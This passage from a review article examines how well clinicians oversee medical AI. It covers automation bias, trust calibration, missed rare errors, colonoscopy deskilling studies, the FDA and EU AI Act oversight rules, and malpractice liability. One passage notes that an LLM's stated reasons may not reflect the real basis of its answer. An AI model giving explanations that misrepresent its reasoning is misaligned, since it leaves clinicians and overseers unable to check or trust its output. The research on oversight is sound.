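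Some of the things clinicians want from a system conflict. In interviews, eleven clinicians compared mock alerts. Ten preferred an alert that let them opt in to the recommended change, and seven preferred a full explanation with a link to the evidence, though this takes longer to read. Eight preferred an alert that didn't mention AI. Removing the label may avoid irritating clinicians who dislike the term, but it withholds a fact they might need to judge the advice. Each pair of alerts differed in several ways, so it isn't certain which feature the clinicians were choosing.

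The Emory clinicians' trust also depended on how sick the patient was. Three-quarters would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% would for a critically ill patient in intensive care. Clinicians may reasonably want greater certainty when more is at stake, but the severity of a patient's illness is not necessarily a good guide to when the AI is wrong. When Sivaraman and colleagues tested their sepsis model on 6,928 past patients, its estimated advantage over the treating clinicians disappeared in some complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. They found no such drop among the most severely ill patients, although that estimate was imprecise. For this model, complexity would probably be a better reason for caution than severity.

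### Should designers try to raise trust?

Like Lee and See, Jackson and colleagues argue that trust should match a system's competence, not simply increase. Suppose, for example, that an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and that clinicians accept 85% of its correct outputs and catch 50% of its errors, roughly as Choudhury's participants did.

| Change in design | Right outputs accepted | Errors caught | Correct decisions |
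| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 765 | 50 | 815 |
| Clinicians accept 10 points more of everything | 855 | 40 | 895 |
| Clinicians catch 10 points more of the errors | 765 | 60 | 825 |
| Clinicians accept 10 points more right outputs and catch 10 points more errors | 855 | 60 | 915 |

In this example, raising trust across the board does better than helping clinicians catch more errors, because right outputs outnumber wrong ones nine to one. This is a reason to build trust in an accurate system that clinicians tend to ignore. But raising trust also lets ten more errors through, and it stops being worthwhile if accepting an error does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right output, as it might with a missed brain bleed.

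Only the last design leads to more correct decisions than the 900 that the AI would make alone. It requires outputs that are easier to check, so that clinicians can confirm the right ones and spot the wrong ones. Clinicians may then trust the AI more in the cases where it is right. Explanations, the feature clinicians ask for most, have rarely had this effect.

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) take the criticism further in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, arguing that trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task, which they call a "TRAP", are often the wrong measures. Clinicians accept parts of a recommendation, so counting acceptances misses some of its influence. In a study, the advice arrives while the clinician is deciding, but in a hospital it may arrive after the clinician has placed the order. The AI's task may be only one part of the clinician's goal, so a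 wrong diagnosis could still prompt a test that improves the patient's care. The AI may also be useful for something nobody measured, such as explaining a decision to a patient.

The sepsis studies support the point about partial acceptance well. The further tests an AI prompts can be unnecessary, though. In Kim's study, false marks led inexperienced radiologists to request more follow-up scans for harmless spots. A study that credits an AI for prompting useful tests should also count the useless ones. An unexpected benefit also doesn't make a tool safer. A heatmap could help a doctor explain a diagnosis to a patient, but it could also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing to both of them.

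Sivaraman and colleagues still want researchers to use these measures, but in realistic work, and to follow the clinician's later decisions as well. When a drafted message goes out with one click, whether the clinician accepts an error is still close to the outcome that matters. In sepsis treatment, a clinician may adopt half of a plan now and the rest two hours later, so researchers would need to follow the patient's treatment for at least that long.

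## Does oversight hold up over months of use?

Most experiments on overreliance take place in one or a few sessions, but a clinician may use the same tool every day for years. Over that time, clinicians can learn how reliable the tool is, which should improve their oversight. They can also start to check less because errors are rare, or get out of practice at doing the task without AI. If a hospital's results get worse, it needs to know whether clinicians have stopped looking for errors or can no longer recognise them, because the two problems need different remedies.

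### Learning from patients' outcomes

Clinicians often see what happens to their patients, which could help them notice when an AI is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients "highly sensitive" to a new drug and the other half "lowly sensitive". The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

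The labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| Drug and AI label | Patients given the drug | Average rating | Correct rating |
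| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective drug, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug, "lowly sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug, "lowly sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians did not learn from the outcomes that the labels were wrong, partly because their own decisions shaped what they saw. In the first experiment, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would have recovered, compared with 48% of the others, because more of them got the drug. A physician could discover the error only by comparing the treated patients in one group with the treated patients in the other.

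In the second experiment, about 70% of "highly sensitive" patients recovered whether or not they took the drug. But the average physician treated 23 of these patients and left seven untreated, and so would have seen about 16 recover with the drug and only five without it. The larger number of recoveries after treatment could make the drug seem effective. Physicians who gave the drug to more "lowly sensitive" patients also rated it as more effective for them, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

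The lay people in Li and Steyvers' experiment did learn to correct for an overconfident AI, perhaps because they found out after every round whether it had been right. The physicians in Vinas's study found out only whether a patient had recovered, and one recovery is very weak evidence of whether a label was correct. Clinicians in practice also often learn only how the patient did.

The experiments were very artificial. The physicians saw no medical history or test results, and nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, so it was reasonable to give the labels some weight. No group received labels from another source, such as a laboratory test, so the results don't show that physicians defer to AI in particular. The physicians' attitudes to AI had no detectable effect on how often they gave the drug.

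A short run of good results can mislead clinicians too. An AI that is wrong in one case out of ten has a 35% chance of getting its first ten cases all right. Dratsch's mammography AI was designed to get its first ten right.

### Repeating the AI's errors without it

Clinicians who use a flawed AI may also learn its mistakes. In an early test of this idea, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked students and online volunteers whether pictures of tissue samples contained more dark or more light cells. The AI was right on 50 of 60 samples but always wrong on one type, those with a 40% to 60% split.

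In one experiment, people with the AI misclassified 35% of the samples that the AI got wrong, compared with 6% for people without it. After the AI's advice stopped, the first group still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% in the other group. In another experiment, the error rate barely fell, from 37% with the AI to 33% after its advice stopped. Participants also tended to extend the AI's mistake to new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, on which it had never given advice.

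These people may have learned the AI's faulty rule, or they may have needed time to start looking carefully again. The unaided phase immediately followed the assisted one, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts for months. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes a case study in which clinicians' decisions changed after they repeatedly saw a model's predictions. The researchers believed the clinicians had intuitively picked up the model's criteria. That would be an improvement if the criteria were good, but it would also make the clinicians less useful as an independent check.

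Vicente and Matute's participants made more errors as the assisted phase went on, which suggests that they were checking less, even though many knew the AI was fallible. In the second of these experiments, 81% said they had noticed mistakes in its advice.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

An accurate AI makes few errors, so a clinician checking its work is searching for something rare. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are no harder to see. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

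Expert radiologists show the same effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session, so half of the cases they saw had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers during normal work than in this session. This effect may partly explain why the readers in Al-Bazzaz's study caught more cancers in a test than the original radiologists had in ordinary screening.

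People miss more targets when targets are rare, partly because they get used to answering "nothing there" and do so sooner. They also demand stronger evidence before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses this second change as a shift in criterion, the signal detection term for how readily someone reports a target.

Some of that shift is rational. Suppose an output looks odd to a clinician in 80% of the cases where the AI is wrong and 10% of the cases where it is right. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, 67% of the odd-looking outputs are wrong. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, 14% of them are. A clinician who learns this from experience will override the AI less often and therefore miss a larger share of its errors.

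More accurate systems can still make care safer. The table applies the laboratory miss rates to 1,000 AI outputs, though nobody knows how close these rates are to those of people checking an AI.

| Situation | Errors made by the AI | Share the clinician misses | Errors missed | Errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI is wrong 10% of the time | 100 | 16% | 16 | 84 |
| AI improves and is wrong 1% of the time | 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 |
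| A fault raises the error rate to 10% again, but checking stays the same | 100 | 30% | 30 | 70 |

Improving the AI cuts missed errors from 16 to three, even though clinicians are now more likely to miss each error. But if the AI then gets worse, as in the last row, clinicians who have grown used to a nearly perfect system miss almost twice as many errors as they did with the original one.

Clinicians may become more careful after they notice a failure, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a non-medical experiment, people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. When the defective work came directly after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they resolved only 1 of 11. The samples are small, but they suggest that a single mistake won't keep people alert for months.

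### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence that clinicians become less skilled at working without AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove growths. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. Doctors judge the quality of colonoscopy by the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

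Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool's introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

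| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. Researchers who looked only at the period after AI arrived would have seen a higher rate with AI than without it and might have concluded that it helped, although both rates were lower than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials of colonoscopy AI may exaggerate its benefit for this reason.

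The study can't show that AI caused the drop, because other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did 1,382 of the study's examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. The new patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, and the reason for the examination was unknown in more than a third of cases. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they were initially highest, which could be a return to normal after an unusually good period, but they fell at all four centres.

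If AI was responsible, the doctors may have searched less carefully on days without it because they had got used to waiting for its marks. "Deskilling" may be the wrong word for this, since three months is a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, so the loss may have been mainly in less dangerous growths.

In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, arguing that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians shift their attention to other parts, such as inspecting the whole bowel surface. They say this becomes unsafe only if a hospital lets clinicians lose the skills they need to work without AI. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors call their study "hypothesis-generating" and ask for better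 trials.

### Did later studies find the same drop?

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. It measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
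| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was gone. But the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the drop in Poland. The inexperienced group had also been gaining experience for well over a year, which could hide some loss of skill from using the AI.

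Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested endoscopists after removing the AI completely, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Polish effect could therefore be real but temporary.

A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), tested the alternating arrangement for much longer. It followed one centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms over three years. Detection without AI did not decline, and it improved among endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas at the start. But the study didn't include a centre that never used AI, so it can't show how much they would have improved without it. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also notes that developers of the AI were on the research team.

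Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, found a more worrying pattern in the Japanese data. Endoscopists found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it, in groups of equal size. Henry and East suggest that the AI may draw attention away from dangerous growths and toward tiny ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that the numbers are small and that these cancers averaged about 2 cm across, so the groups probably differed in some unmeasured way. This explanation seems likely, since a cancer of that size is hard to overlook. But the exchange shows a weakness of the adenoma detection rate, which counts a patient with one tiny adenoma the same as a patient with several large ones.

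The Norwegian and Japanese results make it unlikely that a few months with AI usually cause a large, lasting loss of skill in colonoscopy. They don't settle what happens to doctors who rarely work without AI, because endoscopists in all three studies did many examinations unaided. Trainees are a special concern because they may never acquire the skill. The one encouraging sign is a retrospective study of only six endoscopists, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025). Those who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had trained without it.

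### What could keep clinicians alert?

One option is to give clinicians feedback on their past decisions. Vinas's results suggest that a list of patients' outcomes would not be enough. A hospital would have to compare the outcomes for them, for example by showing how often patients recovered with and without the treatment under each AI label. The feedback should also include cases where the clinician accepted the AI's advice, because clinicians who get feedback only on their overrides can learn that they object too often but can't learn that they let an error through.

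The evidence from clinicians on feedback is mixed. Choudhury's participants accepted half of the AI's wrong recommendations despite feedback after every case. The study had no group without feedback, so they might have done even worse without it. At Penda Health, coaching and rankings helped get officers to resolve more of the AI's warnings but could not teach them to spot its errors.

A simple warning may also help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that people who were warned took on less of a flawed AI's bias, but the participants were not experts.

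Regular work without AI is often proposed as a way to preserve skill, but it does not guarantee it. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend routine or simulated sessions with the AI off, but they did not test this. The Polish centres already alternated between days with and without AI, and detection fell on the days without it. The Japanese centre had a similar arrangement and saw no decline. Vicente and Matute found that lay people who first practised without AI were no better protected from its errors afterwards.

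Working without AI also has a downside for patients. It would probably be small for patients of the experienced Norwegian endoscopists, who did no better with AI. But on a day without AI, the inexperienced endoscopists could find a growth in about eight fewer patients out of 100.

Planted test cases are a more direct way to deal with rare errors. Airport security and medical screening have the same problem, which *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes as stubborn. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises laboratory experiments on seven possible remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only adding bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback helped, and it also caused more false alarms. In simulated breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve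 sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

Hospitals would also need many planted cases to keep clinicians alert. If an AI is wrong in 1% of 1,000 outputs, a hospital would have to add 100 faulty ones to raise the error rate to 10%. Clinicians would spend about a tenth of their reviews on fake cases, and the software would have to keep all the planted errors from reaching patients.

Measuring oversight takes far fewer cases. Evans and colleagues showed that this is possible in a working hospital by adding only about 11 mammograms a month. If a department caught 30 of 50 planted errors, its true catch rate would probably be between about 46% and 74%. That is precise enough to reveal a serious problem, but 50 cases spread over ten radiologists would be too few to reveal much about any one of them.

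Monitoring how often clinicians agree with the AI takes less work, because the software already records it, but the figure is hard to interpret. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and clinicians accept 95% of its right outputs and 60% of its wrong ones, so they agree with it 91.5% of the time. If the AI's accuracy rises to 95% and clinicians check its outputs as before, agreement rises to about 93%. But agreement would rise about as much if the AI's accuracy stayed at 90% and clinicians began to accept 78% of its wrong outputs. A hospital could distinguish the two cases by planting errors or independently reviewing a random sample of cases. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest that hospitals also track clinicians' performance with and without AI separately, which would reveal a drop like the one in Poland.

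## What do regulators and courts ask of design, and does the evidence support it?

The main US and EU rules on oversight concern what developers build into the software, on the assumption that clinicians will catch an AI's errors if they can see the reasons for its outputs and are free to reject them. Hospitals can test whether clinicians do catch errors by planting some in the AI's outputs, but the rules don't centre on such tests. Courts get involved only after a patient has been harmed and someone claims that the clinician was careless.

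### When can software avoid regulation as a device?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Congress excluded some decision support software from that category in 2016. The agency explains how it interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that it issued on 6 January 2026 and replaced with a new version on 29 January. Software falls outside the device category only if it meets all four criteria:

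1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a clinician's decision with recommendations and does not replace or direct the clinician's judgement.
4. It lets the clinician independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on the software.

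Under the first criterion, every AI tool that reads mammograms, CT scans or heart recordings is a device, whatever explanation comes with it. The fourth matters for software that works from the patient's record, such as a tool that lists treatment options for kidney failure. If such a tool meets all the criteria, the clinician's review in effect replaces the FDA's, which is reasonable only if clinicians can catch the tool's errors.

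The FDA recommends that, to meet the fourth criterion, developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the data it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested the algorithm, including the results of validation studies. With each recommendation, the software should show the clinician the relevant facts about the patient and identify any missing or unexpected data.

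In one of the guidance's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails this test. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but the clinician can't see which facts the software took from the record or which ones most influenced its suggestion. The developer also doesn't describe the data in enough detail for the clinician to judge whether the results apply to other patients. The FDA would therefore regulate this software as a device.

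Much of the recommended information is the same for every patient, so it can't show whether the tool is wrong about a particular one. The facts about the individual patient are more useful for that. For example, if a tool recommends a drug and reports that it found no recent kidney test, the clinician knows to check kidney function before prescribing.

The fourth criterion also concerns what the developer intends rather than what clinicians do. The FDA says developers may need usability testing in some cases, but it doesn't ask them to show that clinicians reject wrong recommendations.

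### Urgent decisions and single recommendations

The FDA says automation bias increases when users don't have time to consider other information, so software for time-critical decisions fails the fourth criterion. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for software that uses routine data to predict a patient's future risk of heart attacks and similar events, but it does intend to enforce them if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

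The 2022 version of the guidance counted time-critical use against software under the third criterion. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the agency hasn't changed its overall approach and still hasn't explained which decisions are time-critical.

Experiments only partly support the FDA's claim about urgency. In Rosbach's study, pathologists gave the AI's estimate slightly more weight when working against a countdown, but they didn't abandon correct answers more often. The rule doesn't depend on this result, because a clinician with no time can't review anything. A bigger problem is that clinicians can be short of time even when the patient's condition isn't urgent. The Indian eye surgeons spent about 21 seconds on each drafted answer they accepted unchanged, although the questions were routine.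 Clinics control how much time clinicians have, so a developer's expectation that they will have enough may be wrong.

The FDA's biggest change in 2026 concerns software that gives a single recommendation. The agency still considers a specific output or directive to fail the third criterion, while a list of options can pass. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets all the criteria, the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules. For example, software can now recommend one antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

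The National Law Review notes that the FDA doesn't explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. The software could also mistake a child's diabetic ketoacidosis for a stomach bug and show the clinician a single option, the one appropriate for a stomach bug.

Two studies give little support to the idea that a list is safer than a single answer. In Spitzer's experiment, radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong first choice far more often when it headed a list of five than when it appeared alone, although the list's errors may have been harder to spot. In Sivaraman's study, critical care physicians did no better with several options than with one recommended plan. The FDA's distinction between informing and directing clinicians has better support. In Adam's experiment, clinicians followed a biased model's instructions much more than its flags, though flags also reduced the unbiased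 model's influence.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

In the EU, oversight is a duty for makers of regulated systems, not a way to escape regulation. Article 14 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The developer must build in suitable measures or specify measures for the hospital to carry out, in proportion to the risk. As far as is appropriate, these must enable the person overseeing the system to:

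- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Knowing about automation bias is probably a weak safeguard by itself. The physicians in Qazi's study had taken a 20-hour course on AI, yet flawed AI advice still lowered their scores. After Wang's experiment with knee scans, every clinician interviewed denied that the AI had misled them, so people may know about the bias without recognising it in themselves.

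The EU has also relaxed a related duty to train staff. Companies and hospitals previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI had a sufficient understanding of it. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, requires them only to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

Clinicians need to be able to override the software, but this helps only after they have noticed an error. The physicians in Biro's study could edit any of the drafted messages, yet they missed two-thirds of the faulty ones. A stop button is useful for a system that acts or talks to patients by itself, such as AMIE during its supervised interviews, but it does little for a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis, because the software has already finished.

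### When will Article 14 apply to medical devices?

Article 14 will apply to most AI medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the amendments that delayed it were in force by late July 2026. Makers of these devices must already follow the EU's rules for medical devices.

During the negotiations, manufacturers asked for the device rules alone to govern their products, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, but the EU decided against this. An AI device is high-risk if an independent body must assess it before sale, as with the vast majority. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers certify themselves may fall outside this category.

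The EU could still narrow the requirements before they take effect. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, contains a new provision that lets the European Commission limit certain requirements, including Article 14, where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these limits by 2 August 2027, and they must not reduce the overall level of protection. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed revising the device rules so that the AI Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent.

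### Does access to the basis help clinicians find errors?

The US and EU rules both depend on clinicians being able to understand an output well enough to see when it is wrong. Experiments give little reason to expect that showing them an explanation is enough. In Jabbour's experiment, heatmaps plainly showed the model's fault, but clinicians regained little of the accuracy they had lost. In Xu's experiment, written reasons made lay people more likely to follow wrong predictions.

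However, few of these experiments tested all the information that the FDA recommends. The closest may be Qazi's second trial, where physicians reasoned better when they saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests together with a coloured light beside each recommendation. The accuracy figures resemble the validation results that the FDA wants clinicians to see, but the light may have caused the improvement.

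Whether a clinician can check a recommendation probably depends a great deal on the kind of software. If a tool recommends a lower dose because the patient's kidney function is below a guideline's limit, the clinician can check the test result and the guideline. If both are right, the recommendation follows from them. An LLM's stated reasons may not be the basis of its answer, so the FDA's fourth criterion suits LLMs less well.

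Regulators could ask for direct evidence instead. A developer could give clinicians some wrong recommendations, show the basis for half of them, and count how many the clinicians reject in each half. If showing the basis raised the share of errors caught from 40% to 60%, a test with about 100 wrong recommendations in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test would need more wrong recommendations if each clinician judged several, because one person's answers tend to be similar. The developer would also have to include correct recommendations, because otherwise a display that made clinicians reject everything would appear to work well.

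### How mock jurors judge clinicians who disagree with AI

Courts have heard few cases about medical AI so far. In October 2025 an executive at The Doctors Company, a large US malpractice insurer, knew of no documented US case in which AI was central to the claim, according to Medical Economics (2025). KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026) reports that the insurer's chief executive had still seen almost no AI-related lawsuits by June 2026. Researchers therefore ask members of the public to judge invented cases.

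*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes one such study, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 people read about a radiologist on trial for missing either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Some read a version with no AI, and others read one in which an AI had either missed the problem too or correctly flagged it.

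When the AI flagged the problem but the radiologist disagreed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the lung cancer case. Fewer did so when the AI also missed the problem. Participants were also less likely to rule against the radiologist if they learned how often the AI was wrong, which makes sense because dismissing a flag looks much less careless if most of the tool's flags are false alarms. Publishing a tool's error rates could therefore help clinicians decide when to override it and defend a reasonable override.

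Jurors also judged a radiologist differently depending on when the radiologist saw the AI's result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The mistake and the patient's brain damage were the same in both versions of the case. When the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result on screen, 74.7% sided with the patient. When the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it, 52.9% did.

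A clinician-first workflow may therefore protect radiologists in court more than it protects patients, since answering first did little to stop the radiologists in Pesapane's study from following wrong suggestions. But jurors may reasonably see a first reading as evidence of effort, and it leaves a record of the radiologist's own judgement.

### Disagreement with AI and departure from standard care

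In the cases about missed diagnoses, the AI was right and the radiologist wrong. In treatment decisions, AI may recommend something unusual, which raises the question of how people judge a physician who accepts or rejects its advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), about 2,000 US adults judged a physician who chose a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the physician either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

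In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts, whereas US juries consist of lay people. The table lists the average ratings by the dose the physician gave.

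| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–2024 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

*The article prints 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.*

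In every row, a physician got a higher rating for the same dose if the AI had recommended it, though some of the differences could be due to chance. In the 2020 survey, going against the AI lowered the physician's rating by 1.2 points, and giving the unusual dose lowered it by 0.7. In the 2023 US survey, the reductions were 0.4 and 0.3. The surveys recruited people through different companies, so the smaller effects don't necessarily mean that attitudes changed.

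A physician who follows the AI when it recommends standard care therefore has the strongest defence, even if the advice proves wrong for the patient. When the AI recommends something unusual, the two considerations conflict, and accepting or rejecting the advice earns similar ratings. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that liability doesn't necessarily discourage doctors from using AI. That favours adoption, but it also means that doctors may be legally safer agreeing with the AI they are supposed to oversee. This would usually be the case, since much AI advice presumably recommends standard care.

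These results come from one invented cancer case, without lawyers or expert testimony. The German physicians worked at four academic hospitals and may not judge a case the way court experts do. Tobia and colleagues also note that many malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, though what each side expects a jury to decide affects the settlement.

### Why overriding can cost more than agreeing

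Patients usually sue only when they have been harmed, so a jury is likely to hear about a clinician overriding the AI only when the override was wrong. If the AI flags a harmless spot and the radiologist dismisses the flag, the patient avoids an unnecessary test and nobody has a reason to sue.

Paperwork also adds to the burden of overriding an AI tool. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, *The BMJ*, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. To override it, the endocrinologist has to reassure the patient, document the decision and justify not taking a biopsy. If the nodule turns out to be cancer, she may also be liable for the delay.

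Suppose she disagrees with the AI about 100 such nodules and is right about 95 of them. If she overrides all 100 flags, she spares 95 patients a needless biopsy. But she also spends five hours on documentation, at three minutes per override, and delays five cancer diagnoses, each of which could lead to a lawsuit. If she accepts all 100 flags, she finds the five cancers and has less to justify, but the other 95 patients have needless biopsies, and few of them are likely to sue.

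*Radiologist burnout* reports that some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images. This helps hospitals investigate errors, but it also lets a lawyer later find a correct warning that the radiologist dismissed. If the record doesn't include the radiologist's reason, it may look as if there wasn't one. According to Bettelheim, Bernstein worries that radiologists will protect themselves by ordering more follow-up scans, which raise costs and make patients anxious. In Kim's experiment, false marks led inexperienced radiologists to order more of these scans even without the threat of a lawsuit.

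A hospital could reduce this imbalance by asking clinicians for a short reason after a random sample of decisions, whether or not they agreed with the AI. Disagreeing would then require no more writing than agreeing. Clinicians would still need a quick way to record why they overrode a serious warning, because a later doctor might need those reasons as much as a court would.

### Who should be responsible?

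Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. But clinicians already have little time or attention to spare, and now they must also find errors in systems whose workings they can't see. If they can't do this reliably, making them the final safeguard protects patients less than intended and leaves doctors to answer for the failures.

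The experiments support the claim that clinicians are unreliable at reviewing AI output, though error rates vary widely with the task, but they don't show that review is worthless. In PRAIM, radiologists read each scan before any warning appeared, and warnings they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The claim is strongest where the design makes an error hard to see, such as a fact missing from a drafted note. It also matters for tools that neither US nor EU rules clearly cover. Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that the generative AI used in primary care is often general-purpose and unregulated, and that hospitals often develop their own risk scores for emergency departments.

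There is also a good case for keeping the clinician responsible. A developer can't examine the patient, ask another question or order another test, and a clinician who faces no consequences has less reason to do so when the AI's answer looks plausible. According to Axios, the AMA's August 2026 framework refers to the physician's "enduring responsibility" as individual tasks change. But liability can only motivate clinicians to catch errors they are able to catch. Being liable for errors they can't catch gives them a reason to order extra tests or avoid the tool.

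The AMA doesn't want physicians to bear all the liability. Its October framework splits liability among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In November it called for laws to protect physicians when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*). It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. The AMA has an interest in the outcome because it represents physicians, but a physician can be responsible for medical judgement without being responsible for every defect in a product.

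In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of radiologists expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm from an AI system, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

Having a clinician make the final decision can also weaken patients' rights. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, explains that EU data protection law gives people safeguards when a decision is based solely on automated processing, including a right to information about the logic involved. These safeguards may not apply if a clinician formally makes the decision, even by simply accepting the AI's answer.

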